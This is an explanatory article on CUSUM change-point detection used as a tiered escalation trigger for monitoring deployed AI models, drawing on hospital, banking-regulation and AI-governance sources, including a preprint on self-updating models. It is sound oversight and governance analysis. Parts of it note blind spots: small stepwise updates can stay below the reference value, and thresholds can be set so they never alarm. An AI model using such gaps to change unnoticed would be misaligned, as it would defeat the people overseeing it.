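# CUSUM change-point detection as a trigger for tiered escalation in model governance

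## How a cumulative-sum detector works

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector is a statistical procedure that detects a change in the process behind the data while the data are still arriving. It adds up small departures of a measured quantity from its normal level and raises an alarm when the total reaches a set threshold. E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published the method for factory inspection in *Biometrika* in 1954, and hospitals later used it to monitor clinical performance.

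More recently, researchers have proposed CUSUM for model governance, the rules and routines by which an organisation decides whether an AI model may stay in use, needs more testing or must go back for approval. One attraction is that a single running total can have several thresholds. A modest total might trigger a log entry, and a larger one might require a named person to sign off before the model continues. Each level of response is called a tier and has its own trigger, required action and responsible person. Graded responses to CUSUM alarms predate AI governance. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes a scheme in which an alarm first speeds up data collection, and the faster sampling continues until the alarm lapses or the operators stop the process.

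### Noisy readings and real changes

Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag patients at risk, and every working day staff check 400 of its outputs against the correct answers. The model normally gets 8% of them wrong. The daily error rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, so one day at 9.4% is unremarkable, but ten such days in a row would be hard to attribute to chance. Someone has to decide at what point between the first day and the tenth to treat the change as real.

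*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes this decision in terms from hospital quality control. Common-cause variation is the predictable scatter of a system working as specified, while special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change in the system. The paper's running example is an imaginary model that is specified to forecast blood pressure within 5 mmHg of the true value 95% of the time, so occasional larger errors are no cause for concern. But if the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, a patient's medication history will relate differently to later blood pressure, and the model's errors may grow for as long as the guidelines last. The paper also cites a real case, in which the arrival of COVID-19 degraded an algorithm that predicted hospital admission from emergency-department data such as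 respiratory rate and mode of arrival.

Few deployed models seem to be measured regularly enough to catch this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper calls existing checks manual, sporadic and reactive, and warns that patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a decline.

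The change point is the unknown time at which the distribution of the monitored quantity changes. An alarm before that time is a false alarm. The detection delay is the number of readings between the change point and the alarm that follows it. The average run length, or ARL, is the mean number of readings until an alarm when nothing has changed, so a longer ARL means fewer false alarms. With one reading per working day, an ARL of 250 means roughly one false alarm a year.

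Making a detector less prone to false alarms also makes it slower to detect a real change. A hospital could eliminate false alarms by never raising an alarm, or eliminate the delay by raising one every day. A useful detector holds the false-alarm rate at a level the staff can tolerate while keeping the delay as short as possible. To do this, it needs a baseline, a period of normal operation from which to estimate the usual mean and scatter.

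### The recursion

Write x_t for the reading at time t, measured in standard deviations above its normal mean. The CUSUM statistic C starts at zero, and each new reading updates it:

C_t = max(0, C_{t-1} + x_t - k)

The detector raises an alarm the first time C_t reaches the threshold h. Its behavior depends on the choice of k and h and on the floor at zero.

The detector subtracts a reference value, k, from every reading. While nothing has changed, the readings average zero, so the sum falls by k per step on average. After a shift larger than k, the average step is positive and the sum climbs. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, explains the procedure through this change in the sum's average direction. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends the usual choice of k, which is half the shift one wants to detect quickly. For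 a shift of one standard deviation, this gives k = 0.5.

The recursion subtracts 0.5 from each reading x so that it sums log-likelihood ratios. A log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how much more probable a reading is after the change than before it. For normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that moves from 0 to d, the ratio is d(x - d/2), which equals x - 0.5 when d = 1. Readings above 0.5 are more probable under the shifted mean, so they raise the sum, and readings below 0.5 lower it. The classical proofs that CUSUM is optimal concern sums of these ratios.

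The threshold h sets how much accumulated evidence an alarm requires. A higher h lengthens both the ARL and the detection delay. In the textbook chapter's example, h = 5 with k = 0.5 gives an ARL of 465 for a chart that covers shifts in both directions. For upward shifts only, a standard approximation gives an ARL of about 250 when h = 3.71 with the same k. The values of h and k have to be chosen together. If k drops to zero while h stays at 3.71, the same approximation gives an ARL of only about 24, because the sum no longer tends to drift back down and random variation soon carries it to the threshold.

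The floor at zero stops a long run of normal readings from delaying the detection of a later change. Without it, 100 normal readings at k = 0.5 would take the sum to around -50. If the mean then rose by one standard deviation, the sum would gain only half a unit per reading and need another 100 readings to get back to zero. *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015) describes zero as a reflecting barrier, which restarts the scheme whenever the data show no sign of a change.

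The floor can also be read as a search for the unknown change point. The search tries every possible starting time, adds up x - k from there to the present, and keeps the largest total. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies CUSUM to language models, notes that the recursion gives the same answer whenever the statistic is above zero. The recursion needs to store only one number.

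To detect falls as well as rises, the operator runs a second sum on the readings with their signs reversed and raises an alarm when either sum reaches h. After an alarm, the operator commonly resets the statistic to zero and continues monitoring. *Change Point Models for Real-time Cyber Attack Detection in Connected Vehicle Environment* (2020), which looks for attacks in the safety messages vehicles exchange, resets both sums after every detection and re-estimates the mean.

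### Eight readings worked by hand

The following invented readings could be the hospital's daily error rates, in standard deviations above normal. The detector uses k = 0.5 and h = 3.71.

| Day | Reading x | x - k | CUSUM statistic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | -0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | -0.4 | -0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
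| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.5 |

On the first two days the sum would go negative, so the floor holds it at zero. From the third day every reading exceeds 0.5, so the sum rises daily and passes 3.71 on day 8. Few people would act on the highest reading alone, which is 1.9, or in the hospital example an error rate of about 10.6% against the usual 8%.

The sum was last at zero on day 2, which also suggests that the change began with the third reading. If so, the alarm came after six readings from the changed process. Without the floor at zero, the sum would have been -1.2 after day 2 and only 3.3 on day 8, below the threshold.

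A run that ends at 4.5 can occur by chance when nothing has changed, and with an ARL of 250 it sometimes will. The statistic also does not measure the size of a change. Six readings that average 1.25 produce a sum of 4.5, and so do two readings of 2.75. A small uncorrected shift will eventually push C past any threshold. In a tiered scheme, reaching the upper threshold therefore shows that more evidence of a change has accumulated, not necessarily that the change is more serious.

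### Shewhart charts and weighted averages

The older alternative is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised at Bell Labs in the 1920s. It raises an alarm when a reading falls outside fixed limits, typically three standard deviations on either side of the mean. Bourazas points out in *SPC slides 7*, a set of university lecture slides, that this works well for large, abrupt shifts but ignores the useful information in recent history.

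None of the eight readings comes near a limit of 3. That limit allows fewer false alarms than the CUSUM threshold, so a fairer comparison is with a one-sided Shewhart chart that has the same ARL of 250. Its limit is about 2.65, still well above 1.9. For normally distributed readings and a lasting shift of one standard deviation, that chart takes about 20 readings on average to raise an alarm, while the CUSUM in the example takes about eight.

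A Shewhart chart detects a sudden large shift faster than a CUSUM does. A reading of 4.0 crosses the Shewhart limit at once, but it raises a CUSUM statistic from zero to only 3.5, which is below its alarm threshold, so the alarm cannot sound until the next reading at the earliest. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend Shewhart charts for isolated errors that affect a single observation, and say that detecting sustained shifts usually requires analyzing a stream of readings. An isolated spike can also cause a false alarm in a CUSUM. After the reading of 4.0, one ordinary reading of 0.8 would raise the sum to 3.8 and trigger the alarm.

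The other common chart that uses past readings is the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. It updates an average z by the rule z_t = w·x_t + (1 - w)·z_{t-1}, where the weight w is between 0 and 1, so each reading counts for less as new ones arrive. CUSUM gives full weight to every reading since its last zero and none to earlier ones. With w = 0.2, the eight readings bring the EWMA to 0.96, just under the customary three-standard-deviation limit of 0.99. That limit also gives fewer false alarms than the CUSUM threshold, so the near miss doesn't show that EWMA is a worse method. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, lists both among the tools for detecting gradual shifts, and part 4 of the international standard *Control charts* compares CUSUM with the other two charts.

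### What the readings can measure

The recursion works on any number that someone can measure repeatedly. For an AI model, the obvious choice is accuracy on labelled cases, those whose right answer is known. Errors are convenient because the recursion can process them one case at a time. Feng and colleagues note that other performance measures, such as the area under the ROC curve (how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones), require grouping observations into batches first. In either case, the main constraint is getting labels. Dolin and colleagues stress how scarce they are in medicine, and an outcome such as death or a second cancer may take years to appear.

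An overall average can also hide a failure that affects one group. In the hospital example, if a tenth of the daily cases come from one group of patients and that group's error rate doubles from 8% to 16%, the overall rate rises only to 8.8%. That shift of about 0.6 standard deviations barely exceeds k = 0.5, so the sum would rise by less than 0.1 per day. A second CUSUM on the gap between that group's error rate and everyone else's would register a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, even though the group supplies just 40 cases a day.

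Some quantities need no labels. The rate of positive outputs, such as the share of patients the model flags, is available as soon as the model has run, but it may rise either because the model has deteriorated or because more sick patients have arrived. *Sustaining model performance for covid-19 detection from dynamic audio data* (2024) uses the input data instead. It computes a statistical distance between the recordings used in development and later ones, then applies CUSUM to the relative change in that distance from one value to the next.

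In *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, Nagaraj (2026) proposes monitoring behavioural divergence in models that keep learning after deployment. The organisation keeps a fixed set of inputs and records the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs before and after each update. The reading is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. To calculate it, the organisation multiplies each output's old probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the old probability to the new one, then adds the results over all outputs and inputs. If an update changes the probabilities of a question's two possible answers from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%, that question contributes about 0.02. If an update changes no probabilities, the reading is zero.

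Nagaraj prefers this to measuring changes in the model's internal weights, because a small change in the weights can affect the outputs more than a large one. But each reading compares a model only with its immediate predecessor, so a model that shifts back and forth can accumulate as much divergence as one that moves steadily away from the originally approved version. Nagaraj therefore treats accumulated divergence as a measure of total change rather than of distance from that version.

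Researchers have also applied CUSUM to more specialised quantities. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applies a CUSUM chart to calibration, the property that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* applies one to a language model's uncertainty across reasoning steps, to detect the point at which the model becomes confident. That change is desirable, but the arithmetic is the same for good and bad changes, so whoever receives an alarm has to judge which kind it is.

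A CUSUM detector responds only to the quantity it monitors. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI scribe that writes clinical notes and an AI judge, a second model, that scores them. If the notes began to omit follow-up instructions while the judge's scores held steady, a CUSUM on the scores would not raise an alarm. The paper therefore proposes monitoring how often clinicians disagree with the judge on audited cases. Generative models in general pose a similar difficulty because their performance, according to *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026), spans accuracy, fairness, calibration and the rate of invented content, and no single number captures it.

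The natural remedy is to run a separate detector for each quantity, but this produces more false alarms. Ten independent detectors, each with an ARL of 250 readings, together produce a false alarm about once every 25 readings. Even a true alarm gives little indication of the cause. Feng and colleagues point out that accuracy can drop because the patients have changed or because the relation between symptoms and disease has changed, and these call for different repairs.

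## Escalation tiers in rules and in the CUSUM proposal

A CUSUM alarm has no effect on a model until someone has a duty to respond to it. Banking has unusually explicit examples of such duties. US bank supervisors issued joint guidance on model risk in 2011, and international bank standards contain a tiered trigger with published error rates. Neither uses CUSUM, but Nagaraj's August 2026 proposal does, and its tiers are easier to judge when compared with the existing rules.

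### US guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced its letter SR 11-7, the best-known 2011 text on model risk management, with SR 26-2 (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also supervise banks, issued the same guidance that day. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds that agency's version of the 2011 text, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) announces the change to FDIC-supervised institutions.

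The agencies define model risk as the potential for financial harm from decisions that rely on a model's output. They expect banks to validate a model, generally before its first use, and then monitor whether it still performs as expected when products, clients, data and markets change. This work includes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what later happened. If the comparison shows material errors, or deviations that persist beyond the bank's performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The agencies also favor procedures for responding to problems and a clear statement of who is responsible for each activity.

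The guidance includes most of the components of a tiered scheme but leaves the numbers to each bank, which sets its own thresholds and monitoring frequency based on the model, how much the business relies on it and the available data. It specifies no statistical method, false-alarm rate or sequence of escalating responses. Its reference to persistent deviations suits a CUSUM better than a test of single readings, but a bank could satisfy the guidance with either, or with a committee that reviews a performance report every quarter.

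The guidance grades models by their importance, which the agencies call materiality and which depends on what a model is for and how much business it affects. For a minor model, a bank may need only to list it and watch for signs that it has become more important, while a major one needs more rigorous oversight. A CUSUM tier depends instead on the evidence that a model has changed. A bank could combine the two by setting lower thresholds for a model that prices mortgages than for one that forecasts demand for branch staff. It would accept more false alarms on the mortgage model because a missed change there would cost more.

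The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They also exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they consider both new and quickly changing. Banks must work out their own controls for these systems, and American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticises this gap. In April the OCC said the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

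This affects how far the rules support Nagaraj's proposal. Nagaraj's preprint cites SR 11-7 as its governing framework four months after the Federal Reserve withdrew it, and the replacement guidance excludes the generative models Nagaraj designed the trigger for. The new guidance does keep the ideas Nagaraj takes from SR 11-7, such as independent challenge and outcomes analysis. It would also still cover a self-retraining credit model that is neither generative nor agentic, and it lists the frequency and scope of model changes among the factors that determine how often a bank should validate.

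### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's approach is more binding. Article 72 of its AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to monitor the system after it goes on sale or into service, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must follow a written plan, included in the system's technical documentation, and should be proportionate to the system's risks.

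Providers do not yet have to comply with Article 72. The Act originally applied most high-risk duties from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The later one applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts. Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice its duties follow the same dates.

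Like the US guidance, Article 72 prescribes neither a statistical method nor a false-alarm rate. No single threshold would suit every system the law covers, from exam grading to lifts. But this leaves the provider to decide how much deterioration counts as a problem, and a provider that wants to avoid alarms can set a threshold its system will almost never reach. To prevent this, a supervisor has to set the threshold centrally for a narrow class of models, as bank supervisors have done for trading risk.

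### The Basel traffic light

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank supervisors, sets a tiered test for banks that calculate their own capital requirements for trading losses. Every day the bank's model produces a value-at-risk figure at the required 99% level, which is a loss the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Under the Committee's *Internal models approach*, the bank compares these figures with its actual results over the past 250 trading days, about a year, and counts each day with a larger loss as an exception. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions.

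Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, where its capital requirement normally stays the same. Five to nine put it in the amber zone (called yellow in the original 1996 version), and the supervisor raises the capital requirement. Ten or more put it in the red zone, and the supervisor raises the requirement further or withdraws permission to use the model. The bank has to document and explain every exception, even in the green zone.

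The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates behind these boundaries. It assumes that the 250 days are independent and equally likely to produce an exception, so the number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions and about a 0.03% chance of ten or more, which would put it in the red zone. The same calculation for inaccurate models shows how often the test misses them. The table groups the Committee's probabilities by zone. A coverage of 97%, for example, means that losses exceed the model's figure on 3% of days instead of the intended 1%.

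| True coverage | Green (0 to 4) | Amber (5 to 9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

These figures explain why the Committee rejected a single threshold. If supervisors failed every model with five or more exceptions, they would fail more than a tenth of the accurate ones. Raising the limit to seven would cut that share to 1.4%, but then 37.5% of models with 97% coverage would pass. No limit gives a low rate of both errors. The amber zone is for results that an accurate or an inaccurate model could plausibly produce. For these results, the Committee wants supervisors, before they act, to encourage the bank to supply more information. The best argument for tiers in any monitoring scheme is that ambiguous evidence justifies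 a minor response that produces more evidence, while a major response can wait for results that chance would almost never produce.

The size of the penalty also has a statistical basis. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of outcomes. If trading results were normally distributed, the bank would have to multiply its value-at-risk by about 1.13 to restore 99% coverage. The Committee therefore raises the capital multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70 at five exceptions. The multiplier then rises in steps to 2.00 at ten, partly because real losses have fatter tails than the normal distribution. This calculation is possible with a fixed window because the number of exceptions divided by 250 directly estimates the model's exception rate, whereas a CUSUM statistic provides no such estimate.

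The fixed window also ignores when the exceptions happened. Suppose a bank ran a CUSUM instead, with a reading of 1 on days with an exception and 0 on all others. A reference value of about 0.0144 would suit a doubling of the exception rate from 1% to 2%. Five exceptions on consecutive days would raise the sum to 4.9, while five at intervals of 50 days would raise it only to 2.1, though the Basel count is five in both cases. The count is also slow. If a model's coverage fell suddenly to 95%, the bank would need 100 trading days on average to collect five new exceptions.

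The published error rates probably understate how often an accurate model leaves the green zone. Banks count exceptions against both actual results and hypothetical results, which assume that the day's opening positions stayed unchanged. The higher count applies, so an accurate model has two chances of reaching the five exceptions that take it out of the green zone. The binomial calculation also assumes that days are independent, but losses tend to cluster in turbulent markets.

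Two details of the Basel rules would be useful in other tiered schemes. A day on which the bank cannot calculate its result or its value-at-risk counts as an exception, so a bank cannot improve its record by losing data. The rules for individual trading desks also set conditions for recovery after a failure. A separate test compares the profits and losses calculated by a desk's risk model with those from the bank's pricing systems, and a desk in the red zone can no longer use its model for capital purposes. To regain permission, it must reach the green zone and have stayed within its limit on exceptions for the past 12 months. An amber result is enough to keep permission but not to regain it, which stops a borderline desk from switching back and forth.

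### Nagaraj's trigger

A value-at-risk model may become inaccurate because markets change while the model stays the same. Nagaraj instead addresses models that update their own weights in production, such as a language model that learns continuously from its users' feedback. Validation certifies such a model at one moment, and every later update takes it further from the version the validators examined. Nagaraj calls the interval since the last validation the continuous validation gap. Validating after every update would close the gap but is impractical, so the organisation needs a rule for deciding when the accumulated updates require attention.

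The proposed rule, from a single-author preprint by Nagaraj, is a CUSUM that takes the behavioural divergence of each update as its input. The reference value k is the divergence expected from an ordinary small update. While C is below the first threshold, h1, the model is in Tier 1. Nagaraj specifies no action for this tier, but the wider design keeps a log throughout, so Tier 1 updates are in effect only logged. When C reaches h1, the model enters Tier 2, which requires 24 hours of shadow testing. In a shadow test, staff usually run the new version alongside the one in use, on the same inputs, without acting on its outputs. When C reaches a higher threshold, h2, the model enters Tier 3, and a person has to sign off.

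With invented numbers, let k = 0.01, h1 = 0.05 and h2 = 0.11. If ordinary updates produce a divergence of around 0.006, the sum stays at or near zero. If the incoming data then pushes the divergence to 0.03 per update, the sum gains 0.02 each time. It passes h1 at the third update and h2 at the sixth. If the sum is at zero, a single update with a divergence of 0.12 or more would move the model straight to Tier 3.

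Nagaraj labels Tier 2 an "objective parameter shift" and Tier 3 a "macro-update", which suggests that the tiers distinguish kinds of update. The CUSUM statistic cannot distinguish them, because it doesn't measure the size of any single update or the distance from the approved version. The Tier 3 approver would therefore also want to know how far the current version is from the approved one.

The log is designed to help with that review. The system writes an entry whenever the divergence since the last entry exceeds a set amount, so the number of entries reflects how much the model has changed rather than how much time has passed. In a simulation of 500 updates, a static model produced no entries, a slowly learning one produced 29 and a fast one produced 128. Each entry includes the CUSUM statistic, the total divergence, the time and a cryptographic hash, which serves as a short fingerprint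 of the model's weights. Each hash also depends on the previous one, so changing an old record changes its hash and all the later hashes. When Nagaraj altered the third of ten recorded versions, all eight hashes from the third onward changed.

Nagaraj also includes an emergency stop that does not depend on the CUSUM. It halts the model automatically if the weights fail a test of whether they tend to return to the region that the validators approved. A model can therefore stop without passing through either upper tier.

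### Why the trigger uses outputs instead of weights

Nagaraj altered a small classifier with 24 weights and 80 fixed inputs in two ways to show that the size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to its effect on the outputs. One change followed the direction in which the model's training error rises fastest. The other was the same size but at a right angle to the first.

Over four sizes, the first change produced on average 2.33 times as much behavioural divergence as the second. The divergences were 0.0194 and 0.0085 at a size of 0.1 (a ratio of 2.28), and 2.00 and 0.84 at a size of 1.0 (a ratio of 2.39). A rule based on the distance between weights would treat the two changes alike at every size.

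Such a difference can determine whether the trigger works. With the invented thresholds above, repeated updates that each produced a divergence of 0.0085 would never raise the sum above zero, because each is below k = 0.01. Updates that each produced a divergence of 0.0194 would add 0.0094 each and reach Tier 2 at the sixth update. If the CUSUM tracked distance between weights instead, both models would reach Tier 2 at the same time or neither would.

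The experiment supports the principle, but the effect is modest. Divergence in this example grows roughly with the square of the change, so a change in the less sensitive direction would need to be only about 1.5 times as large to produce the same divergence. Nagaraj warns that the ratio depends on the model, the inputs and the directions tested, but later in the preprint describes equal-sized changes as differing "by an order of magnitude" in their effect, which these results do not support. The contrast may be greater in models with billions of weights, but an experiment with 24 weights cannot establish that.

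The squared relationship also means that the proposed reading can miss a change made in small steps. One update of size 1.0 in the sensitive direction produces a divergence of 2.00. Ten updates of size 0.1 in the same direction would bring the model to the same place, but if each produced about 0.0194, as the first does, their divergences would total only about 0.19. With small enough steps, every reading would fall below k. The organisation could guard against this by running a second detector on the divergence from the approved version, which would keep growing as long as the model moved away.

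The reading also depends on the fixed inputs. If they include no questions about overdrafts, for example, the detector cannot register a change in how the model answers them. Nagaraj recommends choosing inputs that cover the main ways real inputs vary, with extra ones for consequential decisions, and notes that a larger set makes each reading take more computation. The formula also sums over every possible output, which is easy for a classifier with three categories but impossible for all the open-ended text a language model might write. An organisation would have to restrict the test to short or multiple-choice answers, or measure the probabilities one word at a time.

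### How often Tier 2 would be a false alarm

Nagaraj suggests an ARL of 250 business days for Tier 2, or about one false alarm per model a year, and gives no figure for Tier 3. For one model this is a light burden. A bank with 100 such models would run about two unnecessary shadow tests a week, though it could automate most of the work.

The Basel test raises far fewer false alarms on accurate models. If a supervisor checked a separate 250-day period each year, an accurate model would leave the green zone about once in nine years. Under Nagaraj's suggestion, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first year would be roughly 63%, if false alarms come at a steady average rate. The difference is reasonable because a false alarm at Tier 2 requires a day of testing, while one in the amber zone raises a bank's capital requirement. The same reasoning suggests a much longer ARL for Tier 3,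 where each false alarm takes up the time of someone with the authority to approve the model.

An ARL in days also has to be converted to readings, because CUSUM theory defines ARL in readings and Nagaraj's system takes one after every update. For an ARL of 250 business days, a model that updates once a day needs an ARL of 250 readings, but one that updates 100 times a day needs 25,000. If the second model used the threshold for 250 readings, it would raise a false alarm every two and a half days on average.

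Frequent updates cause another problem. In the invented example, three updates separate Tier 2 from Tier 3. If the model updates daily, staff can finish a 24-hour shadow test before the sum reaches h2. If it updates hourly, it reaches Tier 3 three hours after Tier 2, and the live model will have been updated 24 times by the end of the test. Nagaraj does not specify whether the model should stop learning during the test. If it keeps learning, the test would evaluate a version that is no longer in use.

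The preprint also does not specify what happens after the response, including whether the sum resets to zero when a model passes its shadow test. If it doesn't reset, the sum stays above h1, and one more modest change may take the model to Tier 3 even though the testers found nothing wrong. But resetting after every successful test could let a model change indefinitely without human review, as long as each test came before the sum reached h2. One solution would be to reset only the Tier 2 sum and keep a separate Tier 3 sum running until a person signs off. The Basel rule for trading desks is a precedent for specifying how a model returns to a lower tier.

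Nagaraj tested the trigger only in a small simulation, and concedes that the theorem cited for its speed applies exactly only in special cases. The trigger compares a model only with its own earlier version, not with real events as the US agencies' outcomes analysis does, so the shadow test would have to establish whether a change was an improvement.

### CUSUM charts for AI judges

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* applies CUSUM to a measure that does involve an outside standard, the rate at which clinicians disagree with an AI judge on audited cases. It recommends risk-adjusted charts from surgery, which compare results with those expected for the particular patients treated, so a surgeon does not raise an alarm just by taking on harder cases.

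An alarm leads to a review of four possible causes: the clinical system, the judge, the judge's scoring criteria and the mix of cases. The review should be proportionate to the risk. The paper sets no tiers, thresholds or false-alarm rate, but it lists two other events that should trigger a review: the return of a known failure and a report of serious harm. These triggers are a sensible addition to any tiered scheme, because the review of a serious injury to a patient should not have to wait for a running total to reach a threshold.

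Finding the cause may be harder than detecting the change. The paper cites an audit of three commercial AI scribes in which a new instruction to the judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. That jump would probably push a chart of disagreements past any threshold even if the scribes' notes had not changed. The paper recommends that staff regularly have the judge rescore a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, since a change in those scores means the judge has changed. Clinicians still have to review new cases, because the fixed set cannot show how the judge performs on current patients.

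The clinicians are an imperfect standard too. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three specialists using the same guidelines reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Some disagreement with a judge is therefore normal, and the hospital would have to measure how much before setting k. The normal level could change if the auditing clinicians changed.

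The response to an alarm can do harm in this setting. If a suspect judge blocks unsafe outputs or sends urgent cases to a doctor, turning it off removes a safeguard. The paper therefore recommends that hospitals test the fallback before release and report in advance their trigger thresholds, the changes their monitoring can detect, and how quickly it can detect them. Nagaraj's tiers would benefit from similar requirements, particularly if the sign-off at Tier 3 can lead to withdrawing a model from a service that depends on it.

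### Escalation rules for autonomous systems

A broader scheme comes from operations research. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in December 2025, considers AI systems that act by themselves, for example by placing orders or routing vehicles. It recommends statistical process control, the family of methods that includes CUSUM and Shewhart charts, with an explicit action for each level of alarm.

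The scheme has three steps. If a signal breaches a hard limit, the system automatically restricts the actions the AI may take. If the breaches persist, it switches to a conservative policy. If the high-risk state continues, a person must authorise each decision before it takes effect. In the paper's supply-chain example, the warning signs include factory orders that fluctuate much more than customer demand. A breach makes the system fall back on a standard restocking rule, and persistent breaches require approval from a person whose authority the organisation has defined beforehand.

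Dai and colleagues restrict the system at the first step, whereas Nagaraj does not. A model in Nagaraj's Tier 2 may continue to make decisions while staff test it, so the organisation remains exposed to any fault until the test ends. An immediate restriction limits the damage, but it also makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one restricts a sound system. The better choice depends on how much harm the system could do in a day.

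Dai and colleagues move to a higher step when a problem persists, whereas a CUSUM reflects both how long the problem lasts and how large it is. They do not say how many breaches count as persistent. A CUSUM could supply that definition, with a threshold for each step.

Dai and colleagues say the thresholds should balance missed changes, false alarms, detection delay and the workload of the people who review alarms. Workload is easy to overlook when each detector has its own ARL, since the same few reviewers may receive the alarms from all of them. Dai and colleagues also call for a designated person to own each escalation, and for a record of the system's state, the trigger, the action and the reason for it. Nagaraj's log records the model's state and the trigger but has no field for what people did or why.

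The available time limits what the upper tiers can require. Dai and colleagues note that supply chains change over hours to weeks, which leaves time for tests and human approval, while vehicles and aircraft operate on a scale of milliseconds to minutes. A 24-hour shadow test cannot prevent harm that could occur within a second of the change. In those settings the system has to apply the first restrictions itself, and people can only decide afterwards whether to lift them.

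## What the theorems prove about detection delay

The time available for a shadow test or a human decision depends partly on how soon the alarm follows the change. Mathematicians have proved how short that delay can be at a given false-alarm rate, and that under certain conditions no rule beats CUSUM. These proofs came long after Page introduced the method. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) write in *Quickest Change Detection* that he wanted a scheme that was easy to run and performed well, and did not set out to prove it optimal. Nagaraj cites the later proofs as the reason for choosing CUSUM as a governance trigger, so their conditions matter.

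### CUSUM as a sum of log-likelihood ratios

The theorems concern a CUSUM that knows two distributions in advance: f0, which the readings follow before the change, and f1, which they follow afterwards. Each reading adds its log-likelihood ratio to the sum:

C_t = max(0, C_{t-1} + ln(f1(x_t)/f0(x_t)))

For normal readings with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises from 0 to d, the densities before and after the change are proportional to exp(-x²/2) and exp(-(x - d)²/2). The second divided by the first is exp(dx - d²/2), and its logarithm is the d(x - d/2) given earlier. Dividing this logarithm by d gives the earlier recursion with k = d/2, which is why textbooks advise setting k at half the shift. A threshold of h for the log-likelihood sum then becomes h/d for the sum of x - k. In the hospital example d is 1, so h = 3.71 is the threshold for both sums.

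After the change, the log-likelihood ratio averages D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f1 from f0. D measures how much evidence of the change a typical reading provides, and it equals d²/2 for the normal shift. Nagaraj's behavioural divergence is also a Kullback-Leibler divergence, but it is the reading itself, while D compares the distribution of those readings in normal operation with their distribution after something has gone wrong.

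### Lorden's worst case

No rule is the quickest for every change point. A rule that uses up most of its allowance of false alarms in the first week will detect a change in that week sooner than CUSUM does, but a change in the tenth week much later. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, addressed this by judging each rule on its worst-case detection delay. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, much of Lorden's early work on change points grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

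Let T be the reading at which a rule raises its alarm and n the first reading after the change. Lorden's measure of delay is

J(T) = sup_n ess sup E_n[(T - n + 1)^+ | x_1, ..., x_{n-1}]

In the formula, T - n + 1 is the number of changed readings up to and including the alarm, and the plus sign replaces negative values, which would mean a false alarm, with zero. E_n is the average over all possible outcomes from reading n onwards, given the readings before it. The essential supremum, "ess sup", takes the longest average delay over all possible earlier readings, ignoring any that have zero probability. The outer supremum then takes the worst change point. The goal is to minimize J(T) among rules with an ARL of at least γ. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes J as the longest average delay that a rule guarantees, however the readings behaved before the change.

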